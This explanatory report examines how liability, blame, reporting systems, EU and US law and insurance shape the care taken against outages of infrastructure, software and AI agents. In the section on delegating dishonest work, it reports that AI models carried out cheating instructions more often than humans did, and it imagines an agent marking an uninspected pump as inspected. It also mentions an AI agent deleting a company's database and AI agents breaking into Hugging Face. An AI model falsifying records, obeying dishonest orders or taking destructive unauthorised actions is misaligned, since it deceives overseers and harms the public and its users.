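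Very few customers left CrowdStrike after the crash. In the first full quarter afterward, the company kept over 97% of its existing subscription revenue, less than half a percentage point below the previous figure, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Customers punished the company mainly by buying less. Sales to large companies took 15% longer to complete than a year earlier, according to Morningstar. Latka calculates in *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* that net retention fell from 119% to 112%, meaning that customers who had paid $100 a year earlier now paid $112 on average, down from $119. More than a year after the crash, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a survey in which customers' spending plans had improved but had not returned to their earlier peak.

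Roughly calculated, this punishment came to somewhat over $200 million, a loss of seven percentage points on more than $3 billion of annual subscription revenue. That is about 4% of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated the crash cost Fortune 500 companies, or about 12% if the effect lasted three years. In the worked model, a company that bore 12% of a loss would spend about a quarter of the ideal amount on precautions. The true figure may be lower, because CrowdStrike was giving away products and some of the fall might have happened anyway.

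CrowdStrike's punishment has largely ended. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $3.86 billion at the end of July 2024, according to the company, to $6.26 billion in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). It added 58% more recurring revenue in the latest quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier, and 24/7 Wall St. put its market value at about $235 billion.

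Customers may have had good reason to stay with CrowdStrike. Replacing security software on thousands of machines is expensive and risky, and a rival's product may have similar flaws. CrowdStrike had also become less likely to repeat this mistake.

Within days of the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send new files to a small group of machines before releasing them in stages. On 6 August, 18 days after the crash, CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported that the new tests and release stages were in place. The company then let customers control when they received the files and asked two outside firms to review its code and quality control, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. In September, SecurityWeek reported, senior executive Adam Meyers told a House subcommittee that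 the company could now withdraw a bad file before it reached most customers. By the first anniversary of the crash, Falcon could also detect when a machine was crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

CrowdStrike made the most important repairs before Delta sued in October 2024, and long before any ruling. But Delta's chief executive had already threatened to sue, and Congress was asking questions, so the speed of the repairs does not show which pressure produced them. The Stack reported criticism that CrowdStrike's analysis had not examined the organisational arrangements that let several checks fail at once.

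Companies therefore face pressures other than liability to be careful, but these only partly substitute for it and mostly act after a failure, because customers cannot easily punish carelessness they cannot see. Before July 2024, few customers could have known that CrowdStrike released these files to everyone at once, so most had no reason to pay less for its product.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

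More blame can also make a system less safe, because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found that detected errors were more common in units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

Edmondson argued that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. In the strict units, nurses feared humiliation. One said a mistake had made her feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In the open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

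Suppose a strict unit makes 40 drug errors per 1,000 patient days and reports 5% of them, while an open unit makes 25 and reports 80%. The strict unit would report two errors and the open unit 20, so a hospital that punished units for reported errors would punish the safer one.

The study covered only eight units and could not count errors that nobody detected, so it does not prove that the open units were safer. But it is a good reason to distrust any measure of safety that relies on people reporting their own mistakes.

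For fifty years, aviation has acted on the idea that people report mistakes more readily to a body that cannot penalise them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. After the crash, the FAA set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could penalise them.

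NASA removes names from the reports it receives through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and FAA rules prevent the FAA from using the reports to punish the people who file them. A pilot who files within ten days of a violation usually also avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it another way. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, which shows that protection makes people willing to report. It is harder to show how many accidents the reports prevent, since better aircraft and training have also made flying safer.

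Critics of blame-free reporting fear that it excuses dangerous conduct, so most schemes exclude the worst cases. The American system does not protect crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the past five years can still face a penalty. European law excludes wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Reason wanted organisations to draw a similar line.

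The exclusion is a good answer in principle, but it can be hard to apply. The technician at El Dorado forced an installation through after an earlier attempt had failed. Some people would call that an honest attempt to finish the job, and others would call it reckless. Staff who cannot predict how their employer will judge such an action may not report it.

A regulator can protect people who report failures without protecting their employer. The FAA, for example, could promise not to punish a technician who admits to a failed installation and still fine a contractor that ignored the report. But company liability can also discourage reporting, as it does when firms hide forensic findings after a cyberattack.

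### Handing dishonest work to a machine

People can also respond to blame by distancing themselves from the act. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, players delegated an unfair choice much more often when others could punish them. AI agents give people a new way to do this.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people paid tasks in which cheating earned more money, such as reporting the result of a die roll, and let them delegate the tasks to a machine. Participants chose more cheating when they could train the machine on examples or give it a broad goal, because they never had to tell it to lie. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that this happened whether delegation was optional or required.

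In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model. They did not always ask the AI model to cheat more than the human, but the AI models were far more likely than the humans were to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit rules against cheating at the particular task reduced the AI models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Suppose a manager at the pumping station's maintenance contractor tells an AI agent to close every outstanding inspection by Friday. The agent marks pump C as inspected, although nobody has looked at it. The manager never asked for a false record and may not feel responsible for one. A human inspector could have refused to sign, out of conscience or fear of losing their licence, but the agent has no licence, so that threat can't deter it.

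The experiments involved small sums and deliberate cheating, while most infrastructure failures involve carelessness. AI models have changed since then, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about people will probably hold for longer than the one about machines, because it depends on how easily someone can avoid giving an explicit order. This suggests that punishing managers only for their explicit orders would encourage them to give vaguer ones. A rule that judges them by the goals, permissions and checks they set would be harder to avoid.

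### Failures too rare to count

Currie and MacLeod could measure the effect of a legal change because millions of women give birth every year. Homan and Steiner had far fewer events to study. They tried to use only large crude oil spills from tankers, but some years had none, so they counted every spill above 10,000 gallons, which is less than a thousandth of what the Exxon Valdez spilled.

Precautions against small spills do not necessarily prevent enormous ones. In 2010, when the Oil Pollution Act had been in force for twenty years, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and its well released more than 100 million gallons of oil. The tanker statistics exclude this spill because the rig was not a tanker. Neither one disaster nor a decade without one is enough to show whether the Act works.

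A regulator might have to wait decades to learn whether a liability law prevents blackouts. Suppose a country has a national blackout once every 20 years on average and passes a new liability law. The chance of no blackout in the next 20 years would be about 37% if the law did nothing and about 61% if it halved the rate. The country would need 60 years without a blackout before the old rate became implausible, and the grid would have changed greatly by then. Even if the law had halved the rate, the chance of such a long run would be only about 22%.

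Regulators can get evidence sooner by combining data from many countries, or by counting smaller failures and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they occur more often and can involve the same weaknesses as the disaster. Spanish power plants disconnected because of high voltage six days before the Iberian blackout, and a Railway customer lost a database eleven days before PocketOS did. But near misses are also the easiest failures to hide, so blame that keeps people from reporting them does the most damage where disasters are rarest.

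Reporting is not enough if nobody acts on the reports, as at Railway, where the warning was already on the company's own forum. Whoever could have acted on a known warning but ignored it has to bear the consequences.

For rare, very large failures, the evidence only partly supports the idea that more blame brings more safety. Liability for companies that choose the precautions is likely to help, but the evidence comes from much smaller accidents and is weaker when the loss exceeds what the company owns. Punishing front-line workers for honest mistakes is likely to do harm, but this evidence comes from hospital wards and from pilots' willingness to report, not from blackouts.

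## Rules that assign responsibility before a failure

Liability makes a company more careful only if the company expects to be liable. In most of the outages described so far, the parties did not know beforehand who would pay, and some still don't know. Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about whether their contract limits the damages, and Spain's grid operator and power companies blame each other for the 2025 blackout. Legislators can assign responsibility before a failure, by naming the party that will pay or by giving companies duties to meet. Nuclear law has done this since the 1950s. The newer rules for software and AI are narrower, and most would have changed little in these cases.

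### Nuclear power

In most countries with nuclear power stations, a plant's operator has to compensate the public for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or sold a faulty valve, and the operator can usually recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it. Lawyers call this channelling. Most of these countries also cap what the operator owes and require it to carry insurance.

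The United States gets a similar result through insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cover the public's claims for injury and property damage and to encourage private investment, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Victims can sue whoever was at fault, but the plant's insurance pays no matter who that is. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, owners pay an equal share of the rest for every large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion.

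Suppose an accident costs the public $5.25 billion. The plant's own insurance covers the first $500 million, and the operators in the pool pay the rest, which comes to $50 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as the others, so the pool alone gives it little reason to be careful. The risk of losing the plant is a much stronger reason. The pool also gives operators a reason to watch for carelessness at each other's plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant, though they probably feared a public backlash against nuclear power more than the pool payments.

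Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, insurers were paying the expenses of evacuated families, long before anyone had settled how much to blame the control room staff, the designers or the company. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. But about 2,000 people who said radiation had made them ill lost in court because they still had to prove the cause and could not.

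A rule like this would have suited Ohio in 2003, because FirstEnergy controlled most of the precautions that mattered. Estimates of the blackout's cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. If FirstEnergy had expected to pay even for the spoiled food and damaged equipment, it would have had a far stronger reason to cut the trees.

Channelling fits the other outages less well. Under it, households in Spain could have claimed from Red Eléctrica without showing who had caused the blackout, but the power plants that absorbed too little reactive power would have had the same protection as the maker of the faulty valve. In the July 2024 outage, the infrastructure operator was Delta, whose passengers would have received more. But CrowdStrike, even if grossly negligent, would have owed Delta no more than their contract allowed.

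The cap matters less in the largest disasters. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, and the owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 accident, several times the American pool. It could pay that much only because the government lent it the money.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for defective products put on the market from 9 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. Products put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which already imposed strict liability but left it unclear whether software was a product.

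The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive also removes several defences that have worked in American courts. A contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes to an injured person. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because of someone else's mistake, except the injured person's own. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

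The rules on evidence matter most for AI agents. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The order covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept logs has nothing to disclose. Such a company may still face a presumption of defect under a separate rule, which applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. The company then has to disprove the defect.

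These rules would have helped very few of the people who lost money in these outages. Only a natural person can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work, data used even partly for work, and pure economic loss. In the town with the failed pumping station, a patient harmed by the lack of water could claim against the controller's supplier if the controller was defective. In the United States, the laundry owner could sue the careless contractor for a ruined boiler, but neither the laundry owner nor the café owner would get anything under the directive.

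If the CrowdStrike crash had happened in 2027, European passengers could not have claimed hotel costs under the directive, and Delta could not have claimed anything. A patient harmed because a hospital's computers were down might have won a claim, and CrowdStrike could not have relied on its contract or on the fact that the faulty file arrived years after the sale. PocketOS and Hugging Face would have recovered nothing, because they are companies. A private person could claim if an AI agent deleted their family photographs, unless a free backup existed.

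The directive could do more in a blackout like Spain's, which began with too much voltage. Electricity counts as a product under the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that a French grid company could be liable as a producer for a surge that damaged a customer's equipment. A household whose refrigerator burned out in a surge could make the same argument, but a household that only lost power would find it much harder to argue that the absence of electricity is a defective product.

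These rules should make software makers somewhat more careful. Makers of software that can injure people will have a reason to test updates, and no contract can remove it, but companies whose software failures only stop other businesses from working will have much the same incentive as before.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault and covered companies as well as individuals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions.

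The court would presume only that the company's fault had led to the AI system's output. A claimant still had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage. The orders to disclose evidence covered only high-risk systems, a class that would almost certainly have excluded the coding agent at PocketOS. If PocketOS had been in Europe, the directive might have spared it from explaining how a mistake in building the agent led to the deletion, but PocketOS would still have had to find the mistake without any right to see the records.

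The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposed AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed criticism of European regulation by the US vice president, JD Vance, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). That is a weak argument for withdrawal, since the 27 countries' rules on fault already differ and will continue to differ without the directive. Axel Voss, who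 had been steering the proposal through Parliament, called the decision "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

### The AI Act's duties and incident reports

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must manage the risks, make the systems keep logs automatically and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use before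 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2030.

Few infrastructure systems will be high-risk even then. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the system must be a safety component that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be one the government has designated as a critical entity. Cybersecurity tools do not count, so products like CrowdStrike's Falcon would not be high-risk even if AI ran all of their functions. Tools that improve the quality of a cloud service do not count either, which would probably exclude Kiro.

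The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how little can separate a high-risk system from one that is not. A system that detects anomalies on an electricity grid to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk. A system that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because a false warning creates no outage by itself. That reasoning overlooks that an operator at the end of a long shift may act on the false warning. In July the legislators added that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. Under that wording, an agent that can lower a pump's cut-out setting should count as one, even if the water company bought it only to reduce wear.

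When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it within 15 days, or within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would improve on the PocketOS case, where nobody had to preserve anything. The reporting article was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026, but the definition of a high-risk system does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

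Two exceptions weaken the duty. The incident must be a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Iberian grid was running again by the next morning, and engineers eventually reversed every other outage described so far, so a strict reading would exclude them all. Under this article, providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance gives the EU's cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure as an example of such a duty, according to Latham & Watkins, so the authorities that supervise AI may not be the first to hear of such a failure.

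Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That duty comes closest to covering the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have shortened the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it until the agents had finished. The AI Office's enforcement role is also growing, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. It will supervise systems that a company builds on its own model, while national authorities will supervise most systems that one company builds on another's. A national authority would therefore supervise a coding agent like Cursor, running on Anthropic's model, but would have no power over Anthropic as the model's developer.

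### Suppliers to the financial system

Banks depend on a few cloud companies, and regulators have begun to supervise those companies directly. On 13 July 2026 the Bank of England and two other regulators started overseeing the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can require tests of how a supplier would cope with severe failures, incident reports to them and to affected banks, and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Banks keep all their own duties to check their suppliers. The EU has a similar regime and has designated many of the same companies, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google,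 Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

These regimes would have affected who took precautions more than who bore the losses. Several British banks lost services in Amazon's outage of October 2025. A regulator with these powers could have asked Amazon beforehand to show what would happen if its database in Virginia became unavailable, and could have demanded a full account afterwards. The customer who lost $50,000 in sales would still have received a credit of $200. The power to demand evidence would have been even more useful to the FAA, which had to argue with L3Harris over who could hold the network's logs.

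The regimes cover only finance, and the British list does not include CrowdStrike, OpenAI or Anthropic. A committee of the British parliament had asked the government in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. If banks let AI agents change live systems, a developer whose model runs in dozens of banks will pose the same risk as a cloud company, since one flaw could affect all those banks at once.

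### American proposals

The United States has no general federal rule on AI liability. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the question wide open and described courts applying older law to it. One court let job applicants argue that Workday, a software company, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its AI to screen them, which could make Workday liable as well as the employers. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, claiming that its product was defective. California's AB 316 only removes the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

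Two federal bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, let people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings, and bar companies from unreasonably limiting that liability by contract. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with chatbots that harm children, so it is unclear how much it would help a business after an outage. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil claims over errors their AI makes while a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, is using it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how the model works and what its limits are, and the protection would not cover recklessness.

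One advantage of the RISE Act is that published limits would help a grid engineer decide when to trust an assistant. But if the assistant gave plausible and wrong advice about switching, the engineer, not the developer, would be liable. Unless the engineer had the time and information to check the advice, the law would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

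A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 comes closest to addressing the problem that Matthias raised. It would make the developers of advanced models strictly liable when a model harms somebody other than its user through conduct that would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's staff were careless, because breaking into a company's computers is wrongful when a person does it. It would do little for PocketOS, which was using the agent itself.

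### What insurance covers

Insurance lets a company decide who will pay without waiting for legislators. A liability policy pays when somebody sues the company, and a business interruption policy pays for the company's own losses. Cyber policies once mainly covered interruptions caused by attacks, but many now also cover system failure, meaning an outage with no attacker.

Southwest Airlines had such cover in July 2016, when a computer failure disrupted its flights for three days and affected about 475,000 customers. Its insurance was arranged in layers, and one insurer, Liberty, owed up to $10 million once losses passed $50 million. Liberty refused to pay, arguing that costs such as refunds and vouchers came from the airline's decision to be generous and so did not count towards the $50 million.

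Whether vouchers count as losses can decide whether an insurer pays at all. Suppose an airline loses $65 million, of which $20 million is vouchers. If the vouchers count, an insurer in Liberty's position owes its full $10 million. If they don't, the loss is $45 million and the insurer owes nothing. A federal appeals court revived Southwest's suit in 2024. On 27 January 2026 a district court in Texas ruled that costs which "would not have been incurred but for" the failure are simply costs that would not have arisen without it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026). The court also let Southwest pursue its claim that Liberty had refused to pay in bad faith. The ruling makes vouchers and refunds easier to claim, but does not yet award Southwest the money.

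Insurance policies also use the but-for test, which works much better there than in a lawsuit because the insurer has promised to pay regardless of who was at fault. An airline with enough cover would have recovered much of its loss after the CrowdStrike crash without proving gross negligence. But cover is usually limited. Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would pay for only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses in that crash. After paying, an insurer can take over the customer's claim against the careless supplier, but it usually faces the same liability cap, so insurance gives the supplier no more reason to be careful.

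Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one that would exclude claims arising from any use of AI. If a Kiro outage harmed a company with such an exclusion in its policy, the insurer would blame AI and the company would blame user error, as Amazon did. A bank might face the same dispute over a hurried patch for a flaw that AI had found, even if no AI had touched its systems. The broad reading of "but for" that helped Southwest would hurt policyholders here, but courts usually read exclusions narrowly.

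In the 1950s, ordinary insurers excluded nuclear accidents from their policies, as they still do. The nuclear industry's insurance pool wrote a separate policy that "dovetails closely" with the exclusion, according to *Insurance*, a page by ANI, which manages the pool. A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures, but no such pool exists for AI, so a company may find that its old policy excludes an AI agent's mistake and that it cannot afford a new one.

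| Rule | Who pays or has to act | Does it cover a business's lost income? | Earlier case it would have affected most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style channelling | The operator, usually up to a cap | Not reliably | Ohio, 2003 |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, including software and AI developers | No | A person injured because of the CrowdStrike crash |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Where national law allows | PocketOS, slightly |
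| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | No | None |
| Oversight of suppliers to finance | Designated cloud companies | No | Amazon's outage of October 2025 |
| System-failure insurance | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | Yes | The airlines' losses in 2016 and 2024 |

### The case against strict rules

Opponents of strict liability for AI worry that it would slow down useful systems, because a developer pays for the failures its agent causes and gets no credit for those it prevents. Suppose a grid has ten outages a year that each cost customers $1 million, and an agent would prevent eight of them and cause two new ones. Customers would be $6 million a year better off, but the developer would owe $2 million a year and might decide not to sell to grids. There is some support for this worry in India, where a 2010 law let nuclear operators recover more from their suppliers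 and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell for years.

The objection is strong against a rule that singles out AI but much weaker against one that covers every outage. If the grid company had to pay for all outages, the agent would cut its bill from $10 million to $4 million. The company would gladly pay the developer an extra $2 million to cover the developer's risk. When the European Union extended product liability to software, it made a related argument that clearer rules would encourage people to adopt AI. Industry representatives, however, said that dropping the separate AI liability directive could tidy up a patchwork of AI rules, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

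Strict rules may also favour large firms, which can afford lawyers, logs and insurance. To protect small ones, the EU exempts open-source software developed outside a business from its product liability rules, and lets a small software company agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover compensation for a defect from it. The drawback is that liability already deters small companies with few assets least, as Shavell showed. Compulsory insurance could in principle make up for this, but it would work badly while insurers are excluding AI, so legislators might first have to set up an insurance pool.

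The third worry is that rules made in advance put the blame on whoever is easiest to sue. Channelling liability to one party does this deliberately, but choosing who pays is different from choosing whom to condemn. A nuclear operator can raise its prices, buy insurance and demand better valves, while a pumping station worker can do none of these things. Naming a company in advance could even protect front-line workers, because the company would have less to gain from proving that one of them made the mistake.

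A small company in the middle of a supply chain is at greater risk. Suppose a startup sells European households an app that runs on a large developer's model, and the model deletes their photographs. The households can recover their full losses from the startup, because the directive forbids capping liability to injured people. The startup can then pursue the developer, but the European Union left claims between companies to national law, which often lets contracts cap them. The startup might pay €3 million and recover only €50,000 from the developer. Legislators could prevent this by making such caps unenforceable when the supplier controlled the part that failed.
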